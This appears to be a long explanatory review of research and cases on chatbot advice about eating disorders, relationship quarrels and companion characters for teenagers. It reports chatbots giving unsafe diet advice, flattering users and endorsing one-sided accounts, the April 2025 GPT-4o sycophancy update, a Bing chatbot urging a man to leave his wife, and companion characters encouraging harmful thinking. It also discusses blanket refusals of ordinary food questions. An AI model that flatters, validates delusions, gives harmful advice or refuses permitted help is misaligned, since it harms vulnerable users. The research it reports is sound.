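Mentioning an eating disorder in the description raised the scores by 10 to 14 points. Lowering one harm by one step, say from medium to low, adds 1/14, or about seven points, so the gain equals one and a half to two steps per answer. In the example above, the score would rise from 64% to 79% if generalised advice improved to medium and encouragement to low. This is a worthwhile improvement, but only users who disclose their eating disorder benefit from it.

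A chatbot can have a high average score and still give a dangerous answer. One that gave detailed help with purging but did nothing else wrong would lose two points and still score 12/14 (86%), above the best model's average. The share of high-risk ratings is a better guide to the worst outcomes.

The scores are probably also too generous. A clinician independently graded 90 of the answers and gave the same rating as Claude 74% of the time. Claude was more lenient in 18% of ratings and stricter in 7%. But this comparison relied on a single clinician, who did not see the original questions, even though the grading rules depend partly on what the user has revealed. The researchers also capped each answer at 150 words, which left little room for both information and support.

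### Recognising an illness and acting on it

The models' poor answers to bare questions do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge about eating disorders. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written description of a person with a restrictive eating disorder and asked what the problem was, repeating this 20 times and varying the person's weight. ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder every time when the weight was low or average, and 90% of the time when it was higher. Clinicians in earlier research did so 47% of the time for low weight, 21% for average weight and 16% for higher weight. Gemini and Claude did about as well as ChatGPT.

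But the description listed the symptoms, and the question invited a diagnosis. A person asking for help losing weight doesn't list symptoms or ask for a diagnosis. The models also differ from those in *Safer for Whom?*, so the two results can't be compared directly. Together, they still suggest a fix, which is to have a model check the conversation for signs of an eating disorder as a separate task before writing the answer. Reddy and Reddy's experiment used a similar check, in which a model judged each request before the simulated chatbot replied. This approach has not been proven to catch subtle cases.

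### Who gets the careful answer

Wang and colleagues sent the models each question with several descriptions of the user, so they could see how an answer changed when only one attribute did. Body size had the largest effect. Answers from Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher for users with a very low body mass index than for users with a high one, and answers from Qwen scored 25 points higher. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under five points. Scores for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly.

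Wang and colleagues think these gaps reflect the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women. It is hard to think of a better explanation for the gaps by race and gender. The gap by body size is less clear-cut, because an underweight person who wants to lose more weight is in more immediate danger, and a doctor would also react more strongly. But the questions came from a pro-anorexia forum, and most of the profiles mentioned an eating disorder. A heavier user in that position may also be starving herself, and diet advice could confirm her belief that she isn't really ill.

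Disclosure made answers worse on one of the seven harms, narrow views of eating disorders. The models became more careful about diets but often did not challenge a user's mistaken ideas about who can be ill. Part of the decline may come from the grading, since a profile (of a heavier man, for example) gives the model something to recognise that a bare question does not. Claude and the clinician also agreed less on this harm than on any other.

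### When the illness is in the question

Chatbots do not reliably give safe answers when users disclose an eating disorder. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) built 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. Neutral statements expressed, for example, a wish to eat well. Risky ones mentioned an eating disorder, and the user either had the illness, claimed to be a doctor or claimed to be asking for a friend. Requests were also either neutral, such as asking whether the user may eat butter, or risky, such as asking for a plan with a very low calorie limit.

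The researchers sent the prompts to three small models from 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GLM-5.2, by comparison, has 753 billion. A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper then graded 268 of the answers. The table gives the number she judged unsafe.

| Statement and request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
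|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement, neutral request | 1 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 23 |
| Neutral statement, risky request | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Risky statement, neutral request | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Risky statement, risky request | 15 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 9 of 23 |

Pucci and colleagues highlight that up to about 30% of answers to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The 30% figure is for Gemma and Llama when the whole prompt was neutral. The 68.2% figure is for Qwen alone (15 of 22 answers) when both halves of the prompt were risky. Gemma gave no unsafe answers once the prompt mentioned an eating disorder, mostly because it refused. The paper also reports that 44.7% of answers were safe, but this covers only the 208 answers that gave advice. Including the 60 full refusals, all of which the clinician judged safe, raises the share to 57%.

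Qwen did worst on ordinary questions from people who had mentioned an eating disorder. It answered all 23, and 21 of the answers were unsafe. People with eating disorders often seek permission to eat through questions such as "Can I eat butter?", and the relief they get from an answer can keep the illness going. A reply about portions and moderation also gives them more rules to follow.

The clinician's sample seems to contain more compliant answers than the full set. Qwen refused none of the 45 risky-statement prompts in her sample. In the full set, it refused 46% of such prompts with a neutral request and 70% of those with a risky one, according to a program that sorted the answers. If those refusals were safe and her failure rates hold for the remaining answers, about 49% of Qwen's answers to neutral requests and 21% of its answers to risky ones would be unsafe, compared with 91% and 68%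 in the sample. The mix of requests may explain some of the difference. Questions asking permission to eat something made up 83% of the full set, and Qwen refused 59% of them but only 4% of requests for meal plans and recommendations.

Small changes in wording also affected the responses. Qwen complied more often when the user claimed to be a doctor, and safeguards tended to be weaker when prompts used less familiar names for eating disorders. When users stated their gender, Llama refused 67% of prompts from men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. If refusing is the safer response, this gender gap is the opposite of the one in *Safer for Whom?*, so the direction of such biases probably varies between models.

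The title refers to intrusive, distressing thoughts about food, which clinicians call food noise. Pucci and colleagues searched the answers for words that might encourage such thoughts. When the whole prompt was neutral, about 9% of the words matched. This figure is hard to interpret because the list includes "broccoli", "fresh" and "sliced", which appear in almost any recipe. The clinician's comments are more informative. She objected to answers that sorted foods into good and bad or implied that everyone would like to weigh less.

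### Longer conversations with larger models

The forum questions and the constructed prompts each got a single reply. The company mpathic, which advises AI developers on safety, tested conversations with several turns and announced the results in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). Licensed clinicians wrote the scenarios, and trained clinicians graded how well the model detected, understood and responded to the risk.

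Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the company tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. The models handled explicit talk of suicide fairly well but did worse on eating disorders, where the signs often looked like dieting, discipline or fitness. In one conversation that GeekWire describes, a user mentioned in passing a medicine people misuse to lose weight. The model called this a "smart mom move" and asked which brand she used.

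Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to what clinicians would do and had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was good at offering support but was the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the danger was high than when the signs were subtle. Newer versions of all three models are now available.

Mpathic discloses that it sells services to some of the developers whose models it ranked. A low score for the whole industry also helps its business. But its finding that subtle cases are the hardest agrees with the academic results. The benchmark and the academic studies are not fully independent of one another, because Fitzsimmons-Craft advised Winecoff and Klyman, co-wrote *Safer for Whom?* and endorsed the benchmark.

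Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that advice tends to get worse as conversations go on. If so, tests based on a single reply make chatbots look safer than they are in normal use.

### Refusing or helping

Judging by Gemma 2's record, a chatbot could score well on safety by refusing whenever a user mentions an eating disorder. The clinician judged every refusal safe because it contained no advice that could do harm, but she did not grade whether it helped. If a woman with bulimia asks whether she can eat her mother's cake and gets a refusal, she may conclude that the question is too dangerous even for a chatbot to answer. The specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted doubted that sending people to an official factsheet is enough, especially for those who are isolated.

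Refusing also doesn't help users who haven't mentioned an illness. To protect them, a product would have to guess who is ill and turn those people away. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 people who ask for a diet plan have an eating disorder, and that a classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 people who are ill and 95 who are not, and miss 10 who are ill. These numbers are invented, but whenever the illness is uncommon among users, most of the people turned away would be well.

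Social media companies have already tried strict removal of harmful content. When Instagram limited searches for hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users changed the spellings and became more involved in the content. Elsewhere, moderators removed posts about recovery along with the dangerous ones, and the people who had written about recovery felt erased.

Clinicians engage with diet questions without answering them directly. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist, told Winecoff and Klyman how she might respond to a patient who asks why she needs so many calories. Erwin would remark that the patient sounds unsure about how to nourish herself and ask what that means to her, rather than argue about the number. Under Wang and colleagues' grading rules, a low-risk answer on diet similarly engages with the question, but gives no personal targets and explains that general guidance may not suit this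 user.

Newer models may already be moving in this direction. The three in *Safer for Whom?* flatly refused in 0.04% of cases, while the older ones in *Food Noise & False Safety* refused 64% of prompts. But the papers defined refusal differently, and only *Food Noise & False Safety* counted answers that declined the request but responded to the user's situation.

When users give no sign of illness, the most practical step may be for the chatbot to ask, before offering a plan, why they want to lose weight and whether eating has ever been a problem. Some users would lie, but others would answer honestly or stop to think. For everyone else, this adds only one message. The chatbots that planned diets for invented overweight teenagers could have asked the same questions. If the answers leave doubt, the chatbot can still help with regular meals, cooking or finding a doctor, while leaving out calorie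 targets and weight goals. Most of the 95 people whom the classifier flagged by mistake would lose little by this.

### Patients over time

None of the tests shows what happens to people who follow the advice. Clinicians told Pucci and colleagues that adolescents and young adults use chatbots for guidance, especially when an eating disorder is beginning. One therapist described the models as the "new internet" and an "instructional magazine". Nandini Datta, a psychologist at Stanford, told Winecoff and Klyman that young people who use a chatbot for dangerous weight-loss strategies may get sick faster. In December 2026, Chatterjee and Rascoe discussed the same concern on the American broadcaster NPR in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*. Therapists are well placed to notice a new habit among their patients, but they meet only people who reach treatment, so they don't see users whom a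 chatbot persuaded to seek help early or those who never seek it.

The closest thing to a study of patients is a ten-day trial of a chatbot for managing eating disorders, run by Choi and co-workers and described by Winecoff and Klyman. Participants valued being able to talk without feeling judged, but the chatbot sometimes encouraged impulsive reactions, turned attention to weight or supported dieting. Participants trusted it highly, which may have made them less likely to question a bad reply. Ten days is too short to see a relapse, and eating disorders often last for years.

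Researchers could run longer studies without assigning anyone to harmful advice. Clinics could ask new patients about their chatbot use, record their symptoms and weight over a year or two, and, with consent, collect the conversations. The records would have to show whether heavy use came before or after a patient's decline. A developer could also introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users and compare the two groups' outcomes. Either study would need far more participants than the Choi trial, and the second would need a developer willing to share the results.

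## Relationship advice that takes the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually write a great deal, but almost all of it is their own side of the story. A chatbot that accepts this account can encourage someone to leave a partner, cut off a parent or refuse to apologise, although the other person would describe the events differently. Chatbots agree too readily both because they are given only one side and because developers train them on the ratings of people who like to be agreed with.

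### One party's account

A user might write that her husband "sulked for days" because she went out with friends. "Sulked" is her judgement of his behaviour, and the model's most likely reply accepts it. A friend might know that he had been ill that week, and a counsellor could invite him to the next session, but the model has only her account, written while she is angry with him.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user wrote of having a "psycho girlfriend". A Qwen model replied that she might be showing some concerning behaviours, while GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels and asked what had been happening.

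The same researchers measured how often models side with whoever is writing. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and 11 models then gave a verdict on both versions. In 48% of the disputes, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did this in 15% of disputes, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40%, and the seven open-weight models in 49% to 68%.

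The exact rates are uncertain because the posts were rewritten automatically. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports a short audit in which 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten post left out what the wrongdoer had done, "not wrong" was a reasonable verdict on that version. Using only the posts that kept the important details lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

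Cheng and her colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user seemed to be asking about somebody else's quarrel. GPT-4o then offered emotional validation to both sides in 29% of the disputes, down from 69%, but its verdicts hardly changed. It cleared both sides in 35% of the disputes, compared with 40% before, and the larger Llama model they tested went from 67% to 68%. Even with no user to flatter, the models still accepted the story as told, or were lenient with everyone. Training a chatbot to flatter less would therefore probably not stop it from accepting one-sided accounts.

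Models may fill in some of what the user leaves out with stereotypes. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, looked at posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models were more likely than average to agree with that judgement if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and less likely if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The forum's own verdicts had a similar slant, which the models exaggerated.

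### Why training rewards agreement

After a model has learned to continue text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

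The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Solving for the gap gives:

score of A − score of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is a mild preference.

The second stage of training can magnify it. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes, developers add a penalty for departing from the original model, because a chatbot that pursued only the score might drift into odd or repetitive text. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

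original probability × e^(score / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of an agreeing answer rise by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that agreed with users one time in five (odds of 1 to 4) would then agree about 94% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the factor would be 2.25 and the model would agree 36% of the time.

This idealised calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in whether they agree, that nothing else affects the score, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. In practice, developers also reward accuracy and safety, which often favour disagreement. But the calculation shows how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in a model without anyone at the company intending it.

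Such a preference appears in training data. *ELEPHANT* reports that in three public collections of rated answers to advice questions, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. That difference would match the 60% in the calculation if exactly one of the two answers validated the user in a quarter of the pairs, because the validating answer would then have been preferred in 15% of all pairs and rejected in 10%. The difference was smaller in another widely used collection, at 5% of preferred answers and 4% of rejected ones.

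Raters also preferred vaguer answers, but they did not prefer answers that accepted the user's framing of the problem. This fits the third-person experiment. Human ratings can explain why chatbots are so soothing, but chatbots seem to accept one person's account for a different reason, most likely because they are given only that account.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the rollout the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

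Users soon shared examples of extravagant praise. In one widely circulated screenshot, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls, and ChatGPT applauded the decision. Some of these users had made up their messages to test the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

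OpenAI's staff watched the early signs over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what caused the problem. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and different handling of memory and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, all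 of which are dangerous in someone who has just had a row with a partner.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard question sets, which gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. It also tried the new version with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

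The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who asks whether to leave a husband can press thumbs-up within seconds but may not know for years whether the advice was good.

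The behaviour also broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which prohibit sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good. It also admitted that a year earlier it had not seen so many people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

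### How much more chatbots agree than people do

The rollback removed an extreme version, but ordinary models also side with users more than people do. *ELEPHANT* compares answers from 11 models with human answers to 3,027 questions about relationships, loneliness and similar troubles. It tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the faulty update.

| Behaviour | Models' answers | Human answers |
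|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Is indirect instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Taking the user's side is not always harmful, since someone whose partner has just left may need comfort more than criticism. *Social Sycophancy* found that both people and models offered the most validation on questions about romance.

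*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) examined whether models endorse what users did or plan to do. On 2,000 posts that the Reddit forum had judged against the poster, 11 models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of more than 6,000 statements about harmful acts, including forging a former boss's signature. The much-quoted figure that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans" appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of 51, 47 and the 48-point gap between models and humans on general advice questions.

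Strangers on Reddit may be a harsh standard. In a letter to Science, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected that online comments do not capture how people behave in real relationships, where they also flatter one another. Cheng and her colleagues replied that many users expect advisers to have no stake in the dispute, and that judgements from paid online workers had given similar results. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both letters in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng is surely right that a best friend would often take the user's side too. But a friend may have to see the other person again and can learn how the dispute turned out, which gives the friend reasons for restraint that a chatbot lacks.

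For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, used automatic tools to find about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up only 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the absent person was in the wrong. In other cases it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

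Anthropic suggests that pressure from users is part of the explanation. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback were the only difference, the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations would be about 11%, not 25%. Users' one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matter more.

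Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users argued back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. To test the models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models. A Claude model did the grading, and the company has an interest in the result. Still, few developers have published anything comparable about the advice their users receive.

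### What agreement does to the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether this affects people. In two, participants imagined that they were the poster in one of four Reddit disputes, without knowing that readers had found the poster at fault. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved.

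Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the group with the agreeing model differed from the group with the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
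| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated author (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, as one would expect when people have lived through the dispute and know the other person. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one.

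Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI changed these results. Participants trusted the advice less when it was attributed to an AI than when the same words were attributed to a person, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect users. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the model that agreed with them as "fair" or "honest".

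Participants also rated the agreeing answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticise research on sycophancy for not testing how people perceive the answers. These experiments did test this, and participants evidently did not see the agreement as a fault.

The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral model and no group that went without advice, so they cannot show whether the agreeing model made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more contrite. Cheng and her colleagues considered neutral replies but found that participants often read them as approval.

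*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, whose answers went through a second pass to remove any validating language. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The researchers, who include Cheng and Lee, measured different outcomes this time, so the result does not contradict the earlier one. But it suggests that some of the earlier gap came from the critical model's beneficial effect on participants.

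Their longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think close relationships seemed less satisfying compared with the chatbot because they take effort. The difference is small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics involving doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help someone, where agreement was most likely to do harm.

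When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their 1,500 participants made choices in 30 standard economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82% expected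 the chatbot to drive people further apart.

A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Users also found that chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas people in the other experiments preferred flattery. The results may differ because Conlon and Schwardmann started from a model that was already about as sycophantic as the average product. People may like a certain amount of agreement but dislike more than that.

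Whether these results apply to quarrels depends on why the choices converged. The study's evidence suggests that they converged because the chatbot supplied facts and arguments people had overlooked. People also made some allowance for its bias. A chatbot can tell an investor something new about how shares behave, but when a husband asks whether his wife was unfair, it can't tell him what she was thinking because it has only what he typed. It could still remind him to ask her, but in the Science experiments the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

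### A declaration of love, divorces and a stalking lawsuit

In the first famous case of a chatbot interfering in a marriage, the chatbot contradicted the user. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours with a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It told him that it loved him, insisted that he was unhappily married and urged him to leave his wife, even though he kept saying that his marriage was happy. The newspaper published the whole transcript, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. However, Roose had steered the conversation towards the chatbot's hidden desires, and he was never at risk of taking its advice. Microsoft responded within days by limiting the length of conversations.

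Press accounts of divorces concern people who did act, but they are weaker evidence. In May 2025 a Greek man told a television programme that his wife had started divorce proceedings after ChatGPT "read" the coffee grounds in a photograph of his cup and told her about another woman. That September Futurism reported on more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key part in the end of their relationships. Some said their partners had used ChatGPT to build a case against them. Nearly all such accounts come from one partner, usually the one who did not use the chatbot, so they are one-sided, like the chatbots' advice. A marriage may also already be failing when one partner asks a chatbot about the other's faults.

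In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, a woman makes much more serious claims. She alleges that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea, and told him that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied by email that ChatGPT "scores me as a level 10 in sanity".

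After she ended the relationship, he allegedly used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports on her in the style of psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. The reports described her attempts to get him help as abuse, and she says he sent them to people she knew as part of a stalking campaign.

Doe also alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system shut down his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it after a review. She reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026. He faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

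These are allegations, and Doe does not have direct access to his chat logs. Her lawyers rely on the reports and emails he sent, his own descriptions of the conversations and changes in his behaviour. The reports are fairly strong evidence of what ChatGPT produced, if he did not edit them, but they do not show what he asked for. He may have dictated the scoring system, the accusations and even the verdict, in which case ChatGPT's role would be closer to following his instructions than to misleading him with advice.

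In his email, he wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", and that it accepted his findings only after "thousands of hours" of his input. If this is accurate, it would be an extreme form of the pushback that Anthropic measured. Neither Doe's evidence nor the experiments can show whether he would have stalked her without a chatbot. But a therapist who heard his story would have had good reason to refuse to grade Doe without having met her.

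### Helping someone decide about a break-up

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should no longer give a verdict when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. Instead, it should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. The policy suits a product that has only the user's side of the story. A question such as "How would he describe that evening?" takes a minute to answer and can bring out some of the boyfriend's side, which may change the whole account.

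The policy also risks producing vague answers when the user needs a clear one, which *ELEPHANT* would count as sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* includes a question from someone whose boyfriend had apparently stolen her medicines and kept lying to her. A human adviser told her to end the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and encouraging him to get professional help. Even-handedness can be as harmful as flattery if the user is describing violence or threats. In that case, a counsellor would first ask whether the user was safe, and would not ask about the partner's good points.

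Chatbots can give good advice about relationships. Howe and co-workers, whose study supplied some of *ELEPHANT*'s questions, found that people rated ChatGPT's advice above that of professional advice columnists, though people also rate sycophantic answers highly. In a study by Luettgau and co-workers, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

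Stronger evidence comes from the critical replies in the Science experiments. People who received them were more willing to apologise and make amends, even when the conflict was their own. If further studies with a no-advice group confirm this, a chatbot that disagrees could help people who have nobody impartial to ask. Offering one would be commercially as well as technically difficult, because the same participants rated the critical replies lower and were less inclined to return.

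## Companion characters and advice to teenagers

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character in a relationship that continues from day to day, and taking the user's side is part of what they offer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The survey's definition of a companion was broad enough to include ChatGPT. Younger teenagers may be especially easy to mislead. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*, earlier Common Sense research found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

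### How a role changes the answer

Users create most of the characters on Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services. The creator writes a name, a greeting and a description, and the product adds these to the text the model receives. The model then continues the conversation as that character.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a character described as her devoted boyfriend that her parents take her phone away at night. An ordinary assistant would probably mention sleep and suggest talking to her parents. The boyfriend character is more likely to complain that they are keeping the couple apart, because many lovers in fiction talk this way and they rarely suggest seeing a counsellor. A warning or a referral breaks the role, so a deployer that tells the model to stay in character and keep the relationship going makes both less likely.

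The user also shapes the character as she chats. If she dislikes a reply, she can ask for another, and the one she keeps becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply. Over hundreds of messages, the story can move a long way towards what she wants to hear.

Role-play also makes danger harder to detect. Threats and deaths are ordinary in a vampire story, and a classifier can't easily tell whether a user who writes about wanting to die is describing her own feelings or her character's. A classifier that interrupted every dark scene would ruin much of the fiction on the site. The problem extends beyond companion apps. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but had trouble keeping appropriate boundaries in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas.

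A deployer can use a classifier to stop the story and show a plainly worded message from the company. The character then doesn't have to give the warning, but the classifier still has to detect the signs of a crisis.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI that October. According to Fortune (2026), he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a Game of Thrones character. The complaint alleges that he also told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

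In one exchange that The New York Times published, the character responded to those thoughts by pleading with him not to leave her. She discouraged him as a lover would, by telling him how much she needed him, which gave him another reason to return to the chatbot but no reason to speak to an adult. In their last exchange he wrote of coming home to her, and she urged him to come. In a love story those words describe a reunion, and a filter that looked for mentions of suicide would have found none. Garcia's lawyers argue that, given what he had written before, the words referred to suicide.

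Character.AI said Setzer had edited some of the character's replies to make them more explicit. The service allowed this, so a log may contain lines the model never wrote. That complicates the evidence about the sexual messages more than the evidence about the missing referral. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. Even a complete log could not show what he would have done without the chatbot.

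Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One had a 17-year-old son with autism, whose parents limited his phone time. When he complained about this, a character replied that it was not surprised to read of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents. Another character allegedly said it found comfort in harming itself. The other family alleged that their 11-year-old daughter had been exposed to sexualised conversations for about two years.

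The reply about the boy's parents is an extreme case of accepting a one-sided account. He had described a rule about screen time, and the character compared it to years of abuse. The complaint includes a screenshot of the message, which is good evidence of its wording but not of the earlier conversation.

On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. Google was a defendant because of its ties to the start-up, according to the Associated Press (2026). The filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over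 teen suicides* (2026) called the settlements the first resolutions in the wave of lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. A judge had earlier allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, but no court decided whether the characters had contributed to her son's death.

By then Character.AI had removed the feature at issue, open-ended chats, for users under 18. It made the change in late November 2025 and offered those users more structured interactive stories instead.

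### Characters that promoted anorexia

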